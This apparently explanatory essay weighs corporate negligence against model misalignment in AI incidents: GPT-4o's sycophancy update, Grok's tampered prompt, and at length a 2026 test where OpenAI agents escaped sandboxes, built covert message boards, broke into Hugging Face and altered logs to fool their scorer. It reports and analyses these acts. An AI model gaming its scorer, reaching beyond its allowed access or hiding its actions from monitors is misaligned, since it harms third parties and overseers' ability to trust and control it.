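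Hubinger had come close to this position in 2023, when he blamed Bing's misalignment on poor fine-tuning. A LessWrong post from July 2026, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, applies the same reasoning to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI had trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded replies that users liked, and it flattered people so heavily that the company had to withdraw an update. Nothing escaped from a sandbox in that case, and the misalignment came directly from a careless choice of reward. After the account of GPT-4o, the post's author later added a note telling readers to discount much of the rest of the argument, which is about how to train models better.

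### What a company knows about its model

Misalignment can also be part of the case for negligence. A chemical company that has watched its product eat through earlier containers is more to blame for the next spill than one that had no warning. Similarly, an AI company that knows its model tends to break rules has less excuse for releasing it or running it unsupervised than one with no reason to suspect it.

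California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on this reasoning when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Yet the danger he describes is misalignment. In the passage quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI's models fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. OpenAI disputes the suit. But Bonta's argument depends on the models having had bad tendencies, because OpenAI would have had much less to foresee if they had been harmless.

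People with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests, and that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. In the worked example, the training warning concerns the rate of attempts, and the monitoring warning concerns the share of attempts not caught. Both reports rely on unnamed people, though the New York Times saw the messages.

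Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, compares the emails with the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car that Ford kept selling despite evidence that its fuel tank was dangerous. In the same sentence, he says that the "so-called rogue agents" do what their makers programmed them to do. But the comparison holds only if there was a defect that the company knew about, whether or not Marcus calls it misalignment.

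OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit shows how the word "misalignment" can help a defendant. Its spokesman told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the state was singling out one company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI could have planned for a problem that every laboratory had identified, though failing to solve it isn't carelessness in itself if no laboratory can. Neither point explains why OpenAI left its models alone for days. The computer scientist Justin Cappos offers an explanation in NYU's *What Went Wrong*: competition gives companies little incentive to impose controls on themselves when their rivals may not.

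### Training is also the company's act

Critics reply that OpenAI trained the model, so it is responsible for the misalignment too. In The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), a columnist objects to OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company's employees chose the task and designed the guardrails, he writes, and "you may as well blame a bullet for a shooting." Gravestein (2026), in *The great misalignment*, accepts that OpenAI was negligent and that laboratories are struggling to contain their models, but argues that "misalignment is just another word for faulty design." On this view, describing a faulty model as out of line with human values makes no more sense than saying the same of a toaster that catches fire.

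The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, looks further back, to the decision to build agents that take their plans from a language model. He points out that other designs, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, have never raised fears of rogue activity. AlphaFold shows that building general-purpose agents was a choice, but because it does only one job, it doesn't show that a company could build a safe general-purpose agent another way.

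Making this rejoinder means conceding that the tendency exists. Gravestein writes that OpenAI's model had learned through training that hacking internal systems was a legitimate way to finish a task. That is misalignment as safety researchers define it, and calling it faulty design changes only the name. The Irish Times columnist concedes less and suggests, like Higgins, that nobody had told the agent in the Australian case not to hack. But a missing instruction can't explain everything OpenAI's agents did. The Korea Times quotes one that wrote that an exploit was "outside intended scope" and then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

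Safety researchers also have to concede that a company's training produced the misalignment, so they can't treat it as a natural hazard that the company happened to discover. Mowshowitz accepts that "it was an accident" therefore cannot be a defence.

The remaining disagreement is over how hard the models are to fix. A manufacturer knows how to find a bad wire in a toaster, but Mowshowitz says of the need for OpenAI to fix its training so that models stop attempting break-ins, "We do not know how to do that." Acemoglu is more hopeful and recommends simpler training targets and models built for narrow uses. Gravestein says that if a company can't repair a product, perhaps the public shouldn't be using it. If Mowshowitz is right, Gravestein's ordinary product standard would keep the most capable agents off the market, which is about as strict as anything the safety researchers have asked for.

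### Two true claims can compete for attention

The critics' other reply concerns how people use the two claims. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the United Nations' scientific panel on AI for its September brief on the break-in. They say the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure of model alignment, which sidelined corporate liability and turned corporate misbehaviour into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". This is the distraction argument that Nguyen and colleagues also make.

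The people who make this argument can accept that negligence and misalignment can both be true. Tucker and colleagues call a detailed autopsy of such incidents valuable, and every technical statement in the panel's brief could be correct without answering their complaint. They predict how officials will divide their time, and showing that the two explanations are compatible doesn't refute that prediction, because officials who accept both may still spend time on one at the expense of the other.

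OpenAI's change of vocabulary gives the prediction some support. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue and later as the work of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A company is responsible for its own security failures, whereas OpenAI presents misalignment as a challenge for the whole industry. The company may have changed its description because it learned more, and the later description may be the better one, but it is also more comfortable for OpenAI.

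Safety researchers also cannot escape the problem by repeating that negligence and misalignment can both be true, because they themselves rank one above the other. A regulator who agreed with Mowshowitz that alignment matters most might assign scarce experts to training methods before anyone had read the monitoring records. But Mowshowitz has also written about the company's conduct. In October, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he discussed OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers and David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports and resigned in protest.

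Some officials have attended to both. Bonta's complaint describes the models' deceptive behaviour and the company's missing oversight in the same paragraph. Fifteen attorneys general, whose letter Gravestein quotes, told OpenAI that the hack showed it was "unable or unwilling" to ensure the safety of its products, and demanded that it preserve the evidence in either case. But these officials are enforcers, whose job is to look for somebody to hold responsible. The attention rejoinder is mostly about legislators and newspaper readers, who don't have that job.

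## Incidents tested against both descriptions

To hold somebody responsible, an enforcer still has to find out what happened. For any incident, it helps to ask what the model did that nobody intended, what the company knew beforehand, what it decided, and whether better conduct by the company or a better-behaved model would have prevented the harm. Most of the published answers come from the companies themselves, so some are incomplete.

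### ChatGPT's flattery update, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users. OpenAI wrote in its second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

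OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The update was therefore misaligned by OpenAI's own standard, and calling it misaligned does not require claiming that the model is unusually powerful.

User approval influenced the model through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

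This could produce flattery without anyone wanting it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes flattery more common. OpenAI believed that the changes in its update had together weakened the main signal in a similar way, and that this signal had been keeping sycophancy in check.

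OpenAI put only part of the blame on the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that, in combination, each may have contributed to the problem. The company did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much they mattered.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert staff who tested it by hand said it "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy.

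OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The users' approval should have reassured OpenAI less than it did. The trial measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which were much the same things the new reward signal encouraged. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on those measures whether or not its replies were good for anyone, and OpenAI could have worked that out before the launch. Its procedures also gave little weight to the testers' doubts, because the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its measures of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, but it has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

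OpenAI corrected the model quickly, and nothing in the sequence of events suggests that the company could not contain it. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

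OpenAI could have prevented the harm by holding the update back or by training a model that did not flatter. Training such a model would have required choosing different rewards, or testing for sycophancy and retraining, so both remedies depended on the company. The word "misalignment" is still more specific than "product failure" here, because it identifies the kind of fault. OpenAI had to look for the fault in what it had rewarded, rather than in a line of code.

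### Grok's remarks on "white genocide", May 2025

About two weeks after the rollback, another chatbot failed in a way that had much less to do with training. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about the statistics of Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson.

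xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without authorization, and had directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company has a review process for such changes, which it said "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

If that account is right, Grok roughly followed its instructions. SpaceDaily reported that when one user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI". A chatbot's explanation of its own output is poor evidence, since the model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause. But xAI confirmed that the instruction existed and disputed only whether anyone had authorized it.

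The model may have contributed a little. xAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the instruction told Grok to raise the subject everywhere or Grok applied a narrower instruction too widely. Even if Grok did apply it too widely, that fault would have stayed hidden if nobody had written the instruction. A model that refused to follow it would have prevented the episode, but companies generally want their models to obey the system prompt, and many safety researchers would be more worried by a model that chose which of its maker's instructions to follow.

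The case against the company is stronger. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), so by May it had good reason to expect another. A review process that an employee can bypass twice in about three months is weak. After the May incident, xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and new checks on employees who edit the prompt, and it published Grok's prompts on GitHub.

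These measures did not prevent the next failure. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of the chatbot's directives. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. He thought such models don't precisely understand their prompts and still only predict the next word. If so, mistakes in the prompts that xAI writes would be more dangerous.

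In May, xAI blamed an unnamed person for Grok's comments about "white genocide". It shifted the blame without the talk of rogue machines that critics worry helps companies do so. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders had only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized, and studying the model more closely would not have helped them check.

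### The Hugging Face break-in, May to July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to judge, because there is strong evidence against both the company and its models. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, and the prototype did most of the damage. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, although they could install software through a service inside its network.

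The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Left notes for one another in the installation service, which became a message board | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet use |
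| 26–27 June | Gained an administrator's powers over the service | After an alert on the 27th, on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A second alert exposed the takeover; OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and made partial fixes |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, got back onto the internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not notice |
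| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19 July | Gained an administrator's powers over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI reported the prototype's model family shut down, then found and stopped one more copy |

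By the end, the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Other sources give some different dates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in the METR and Redwood Research report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, date the start of the ExploitGym experiments to 8 July, a day after OpenAI says it resumed testing. Both dates could be right if OpenAI reopened the system on the 7th and launched this batch on the 8th. The Decoder puts the start of the incident on 9 July, but according to OpenAI's report, agents reached the internet on 8 July.

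Another discrepancy affects how careless OpenAI looks. OpenAI's August blog post says that testing restarted with the rebuilt installation service, and the post's timeline lists the rebuilding under 8 July. But the technical report says that tests resumed on 7 July. If the report is right, OpenAI may have restarted them before it had finished the repair.

Nguyen and colleagues' entry for 27 June also includes the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, but Wijk and colleagues counted those agents between 8 and 13 July. The mistake makes the on-call staff look worse, since it implies that they let a run continue after seeing activity on a scale that nobody has documented for June. Nguyen and colleagues also start their 64-day count on 26 May, although OpenAI says only that its team's first sighting was around that date.

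### What better conduct would have prevented

In June, the on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the installation service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the second alert eight days later did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That may explain why they resumed the tests, but it does little to excuse the company, because its own staff had already discovered the message board.

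The two employees' emails about poor monitoring reportedly reached executives months before the break-in. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the three researchers OpenAI fired had warned about its internal processes. They don't say when the researchers gave these warnings, so the emails are better evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen.

OpenAI's fixes of 5 and 6 July closed only the routes that the agents had used. The agents still shared a service that was connected to the internet, and within about a day of the restart they were online again. On 20 July, once it knew about Hugging Face, OpenAI required stronger isolation for all workloads in that research environment and at first blocked all their outbound connections. It later removed the service from that environment. OpenAI could probably have done much of this two weeks earlier, although this would have slowed its research.

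Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute goes further, saying in an interview posted on the institute's website that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) had described the test environment as "highly isolated", which is hard to reconcile with what agents had been doing in May and June.

"Perfectly" is probably too strong. The agents used previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI reports that on 9 July two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machines hosting their sandboxes. The Stack relays advice from before the incident to put secure sandboxes ahead of performance, but even the person who gave it said the recommended design would only make an escape harder. A company can follow good practice and still miss an unknown weakness, but OpenAI had less excuse because agents had already taken over the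 same service once.

Khlaaf's case is strongest on monitoring. The critics complain that OpenAI loosened its rules by switching off the filters that block hacking requests and by running these tests without monitoring. The first decision is easy to defend, because a company learns very little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. OpenAI had no similar reason to go without monitoring, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person need not lower the model's score. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning (their "chain of thought") and flagged dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

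OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may overstate what the software could have done in July, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. Still, the attack was not subtle. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* cites security researchers who said the agents had used old techniques that any capable human team would use. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI found out afterwards, although it could have read the agents' reasoning.

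### What the agents did that nobody intended

Wijk and colleagues had access to much of that reasoning. Two of them work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, read more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

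OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Only about 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack sped up, over 90% quickly joined in.

In July OpenAI said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI later explained that its scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

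This makes it hard to argue, as Alex Stamos did, that the model was only doing what somebody had asked. An agent that follows a hacking instruction too literally might attack the wrong computer, but these agents were trying to make a failed test look like a passed one. At least 20% of the agents in the researchers' sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, always to deceive the scorer rather than a human reader. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The findings may differ because the two investigations covered different records.

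Scott Alexander had said in the model's favour that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. The incidents in May weaken that excuse because the agents were working on tasks that had nothing to do with computer security. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through the installation service to reach files that the spreadsheet referred to but the agent could not open. Four days later another agent, which needed an inaccessible file of protein data, left the first note asking other agents for help. OpenAI also describes an agent with another non-security task, giving a social media post a particular time. When it found no way to set the time, it took control of the machine to change it.

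OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Other models also showed the tendency. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a smaller part in the attack, and on 19 July a third model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator powers. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

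OpenAI's diagnosis lists four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents taking over one another's goals. Its technical report nevertheless calls the incident an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Although the scale of the attack was unusual, the evidence in the same report suggests that the behaviour behind it was not.

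### How far the tendency depended on the test

The agents behaved worst on problems that they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI chose the tasks and the limits on reasoning, and it gave the agents no good way to stop and report that a task was impossible.

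After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task. With the instructions and software that surround its public products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of that with the lighter set-up used for research. These were preliminary experiments by a company with an interest in the answer. If the result holds, OpenAI could have made the attack far less likely without retraining the model, though the model would still have had the tendency. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would still be 7, and one can be enough for a break-in. But the agents depended on one another's discoveries, so a handful of them might have failed.

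Some agents declined to join. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another tried to stop a transfer of private data. These models could evidently behave better in the same environment, though nobody has explained why some agents refused and most did not.

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions, but companies can change them, so outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. A clearer prohibition might therefore have made less difference than Higgins and other critics suppose, although the experiments with OpenAI's public set-up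 suggest that instructions do matter.

OpenAI's conduct also helped produce the tendency. The company had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It trained the model while the first message board was working and agents could get onto the internet, and it found that training had reinforced unauthorized communication. Because OpenAI failed to act in May, the hole stayed open and the company went on training a model in an environment where using such holes could be rewarded.

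The break-in would not have happened if the agents had stopped when their task proved impossible. OpenAI would also very probably have prevented it by acting on the June alert or by keeping the agents away from the installation service in July. But to train a better-behaved model, OpenAI would have had to notice sooner what its training was rewarding. The case against the company is therefore broader, even though the evidence of misalignment is about as good as any the public has seen.

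OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase. For at least a week it did not know what they were doing, and it did not end their attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on 12 and 13 July to many agents having reached the end of their runs and to the lack of useful results, while Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own side. These events don't show whether the agents could have become uncontainable, because OpenAI was not trying to contain them at the time. When it did try, it did not find the last copy from the prototype's family until 29 July, a day after announcing that it had deactivated the prototype.

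### Anthropic's disclosure, July 2026

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, after checking its own tests, help separate a company's mistake from a model's behaviour. Anadolu Agency reported that they involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. (Axios notes that Meta admitted to something similar.) Human misconfiguration made each break-in possible, but the models responded differently. One stopped when it recognised a real target, while others carried on, and Anadolu reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Correct settings would have prevented all three break-ins, and a model that stopped would have limited the damage when the settings were wrong. However, three runs with different models and targets make a poor experiment, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic.

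## Whether calling a model misaligned implies it has a mind

One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. Words such as "recognised", "decided" and "deceived" describe what people do, and critics object that they imply a mind that nobody has shown to be there. According to The Indian Express's summary of his argument, the Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio says that "deceptive", "scheming" and "rogue" can carry assumptions about intention that a model's behaviour may not establish.

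In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio also objects to saying that a model "decides" things by some mysterious logic. He argues that a model writes what it does because of its training data, and that people call it a black box only because they can't trace the precise mechanism. That may fairly explain where the text comes from, but OpenAI could not have used it to predict which of its agents would attack Hugging Face and which would refuse.

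In *‘Going rogue’*, a Fortune column, Ahmed (2026) worried more about who benefits from such language. He noted that models are now said to "escape", like prisoners, and to "hallucinate", where a machine would once have been said to malfunction. He called this wording convenient for the companies, because people who believe that agents act autonomously will hold the builders less responsible. Experiments on how wording affects blame can test that prediction, but Ahmed cited none.

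He did quote the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who had told the BBC that the agents in an Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The same column describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The institute said this sort of deception had appeared "without specific prompting". Seth was right to distrust the phrase "going rogue", but his own wording implies that the agents were following instructions, and nobody seems to have told the agent in the institute's test to invent false identities.

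### One word, two audiences

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) explains how a word can mislead the public even if researchers use it carefully. Polysemy means that one word has several related senses. It is usually innocent, but it becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from listeners taking the word in different senses and can deny having meant one of them. Politicians do something similar when they insinuate. George W. Bush used to cite Dred Scott as a wrong Supreme Court decision, which hinted that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, though he had not said so on the record.

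The three philosophers and computer scientists call the version they find in AI "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, then uses it in public, where people hear the familiar meaning. If challenged, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition. Engineers, for example, can use "agent" to mean a program that turns inputs into outputs, often in a loop, but in ordinary life an agent deliberates and may deserve blame. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but in a laboratory it often means training a model on a rough substitute for those values, such as people's preferences between replies.

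Their best example concerns "reasoning". The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, expressly left open whether the model was really reasoning. But its title included the phrase "Elicits Reasoning", so journalists could find the claim there without misreading anything.

LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that speakers always intend this. They hold researchers responsible because the misunderstanding is foreseeable, even if the researchers add scare quotes or a footnote. They recommend following the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who proposed in the 1970s that programmers name a routine G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND and then see whether they can convince anybody that it understands something.

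Much of their evidence consists of technical definitions set beside company descriptions and headlines. It shows that the words have two senses and that the wider sense spreads, but it shows less about what readers conclude from them. The three also accept that some borrowed words have proved useful. Computer scientists took "reward" from psychology, for example, and the term later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine does.

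They say "misaligned" describes a system with unintended behaviour, which programmers would once have called a bug. That definition doesn't mention a mind, which counts against the claim that the word implies one. They complain that developers were expected to remove bugs before release, whereas companies now release a system widely and manage its misalignment afterwards. This is a serious complaint about standards, and it would hold even if every reader understood the word in its technical sense.

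### Goals without feelings

The safety researchers' definition of misalignment also refers only to what people intended, so one can call the flattering version of GPT-4o misaligned without asking whether it enjoyed flattering users.

Many writers on AI catastrophe have been less careful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One paper supposed that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. So the critics are attacking a view that people do hold. But Bareis and colleagues searched in September 2024 and left out blogs and other work without peer review, which they say dominates the debate. Their review doesn't show how the people who investigated the Hugging Face agents use the word "misaligned".

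"Deceived" is harder to define by behaviour, because an honest mistake can leave the same false record as a lie. But a model that is only mistaken will write the false record whether or not it has signs that a check is coming. If it falsifies records mainly when it has those signs, it is not just mistaken, and we can find that out without asking what the model feels.

The Hugging Face agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and some altered their records accordingly. The scorer made no such check. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* says that the agents did not need to "want" anything, because they were responding to the incentives around them. That rules out hostile intent, but altering the records brought the agents no reward in this test, though earlier training may have rewarded something similar. Even so, the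 shortest accurate account of what they did uses the word "expected" to describe a false expectation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance. One can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then working out what a good player would do. This is much easier than predicting the move from the program's code, which is slow, or from the voltages in its chips, which is hopeless in practice. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts what a system does, the system has beliefs and goals in the ordinary sense, and there is no further fact to look for. One can also treat the stance as just a convenient way to make predictions. Neither view requires the system to feel anything.

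The blogger Sean Goedecke takes the second view in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. He points out that people say Amazon "wants" something and Hamlet fears moving too rashly, although a company has no feelings and Hamlet is fictional. He thinks human comparisons explained the agents' cooperation, their hierarchy of planners and workers, and some agents' refusal to take part. The refusals weaken his case, because a theory that fits both joining and refusing after the event would not have helped anyone predict how many agents would join.

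Avoiding such language also risks underestimating what a system can do. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recalls that students of animal behaviour long avoided talk of beliefs and intentions, partly for fear of anthropomorphism, and that later researchers were surprised by what crows and octopuses could do. The parallel is imperfect because language models, unlike octopuses, are trained on human writing and may be repeating it when they seem clever. A model will produce human-sounding sentences about its plans whatever is going on inside it, which is a reason to give more weight to what it does than to how it talks.

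### The same break-in in three wordings

A writer could replace the sentence "The agents went rogue and hacked Hugging Face" with one about a human motive, a behavioural tendency or a company decision.

| Wording | What a reader could predict from it | Whom it names as responsible |
|---|---|---|
| "The agents hacked Hugging Face because they were desperate to pass their test." | They will be persistent and inventive, and will try again if they get the chance | The agents |
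| "When these agents can't solve a task, they often attack whatever they think will help them fool the scorer." | More attacks on impossible tasks, and fewer if an agent can stop and report that a task is impossible | Nobody |
| "OpenAI gave agents it had trained to persist some tasks they couldn't solve, and did not monitor them." | More incidents at OpenAI, perhaps with other models, until it changes its practice | OpenAI |

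"Desperate" describes the agents' persistence accurately, but it also suggests feelings. A desperate student may resent the examiner, dread the result and feel relieved when the exam is over. A reader who takes the word seriously will expect the agents to act on such feelings, and nothing in the evidence supports that expectation.

A claim about a tendency predicts less, and an investigator can check it. Message-board activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks, roughly as one would expect if being stuck triggers the behaviour. Critics are right, however, that this wording does not mention the company.

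The sentence about OpenAI's decisions brings the company back into the account and is the most useful to a regulator. But it can't explain why some agents declined to join an attack that others joined under the same conditions, or show how the model would behave under better supervision. One sentence can cover both the company's decisions and the model's tendencies: "OpenAI trained agents that tend to attack the scoring when they get stuck, and then left them unwatched with tasks they couldn't solve." It is too clumsy for a headline, but it names the company and identifies what to look for in the next model.

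### Seth and Patel on "AI civilizations"

In *The rise and fall of agent civilizations*, published at the end of August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounted the break-in as the history of three secret AI civilizations that rose in turn at OpenAI. He called two of the important agents Philip and Alexander. In his telling, agents became giddy with excitement and died trying to help the others.

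Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of his reply in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, but objected that they do not experience time or anything else, and do not want, assume or figure things out. He thought Patel's language would distract people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, make it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Marcus also quoted the investor Jared Kubin, who described the "civilizations" as programs with permission to write text files to a shared directory.

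Patel answered in an addendum, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He wrote that more than a thousand agents had set up a secret channel, organised themselves and pursued shared goals, and that he would not hesitate to call an alien species that did the same a civilization. He saw no value in refusing the language of intention when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

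This is the intentional stance, and it is a good defence of Patel's words "collaborated" and "assumed", which help a reader follow what the agents did next. But Patel also wrote that, from the AI's perspective, the work probably felt like a week of banging one's head against a wall. That is a claim about experience, and it has no more predictive value than "the agents kept failing". He was also impressed that the agents called themselves a "collective", although a model trained on a great deal of human writing could easily produce that word. "Civilization" falls between the useful descriptions and the claims about experience. Social Europe called it obviously excessive but still thought the organisation it described was new. Kubin's shared directory and Patel's division of labour describe the same thing at different levels.

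Seth had good reason to object to the head-banging week, but his argument conflates having experiences with being able to figure things out. Agents could lack the first and still do the second. A chess program figures out how to force mate, and no one supposes it feels anything. Seth also wrote that agents "do what their code tells them to do", as water runs down a slope. This is true in the narrow sense that agents, like all programs, execute code, but a reader who takes it to mean that somebody wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face will be wrong. LaCroix and colleagues similarly complain that the industry uses language that is true in a narrow sense but false as the public understands it.

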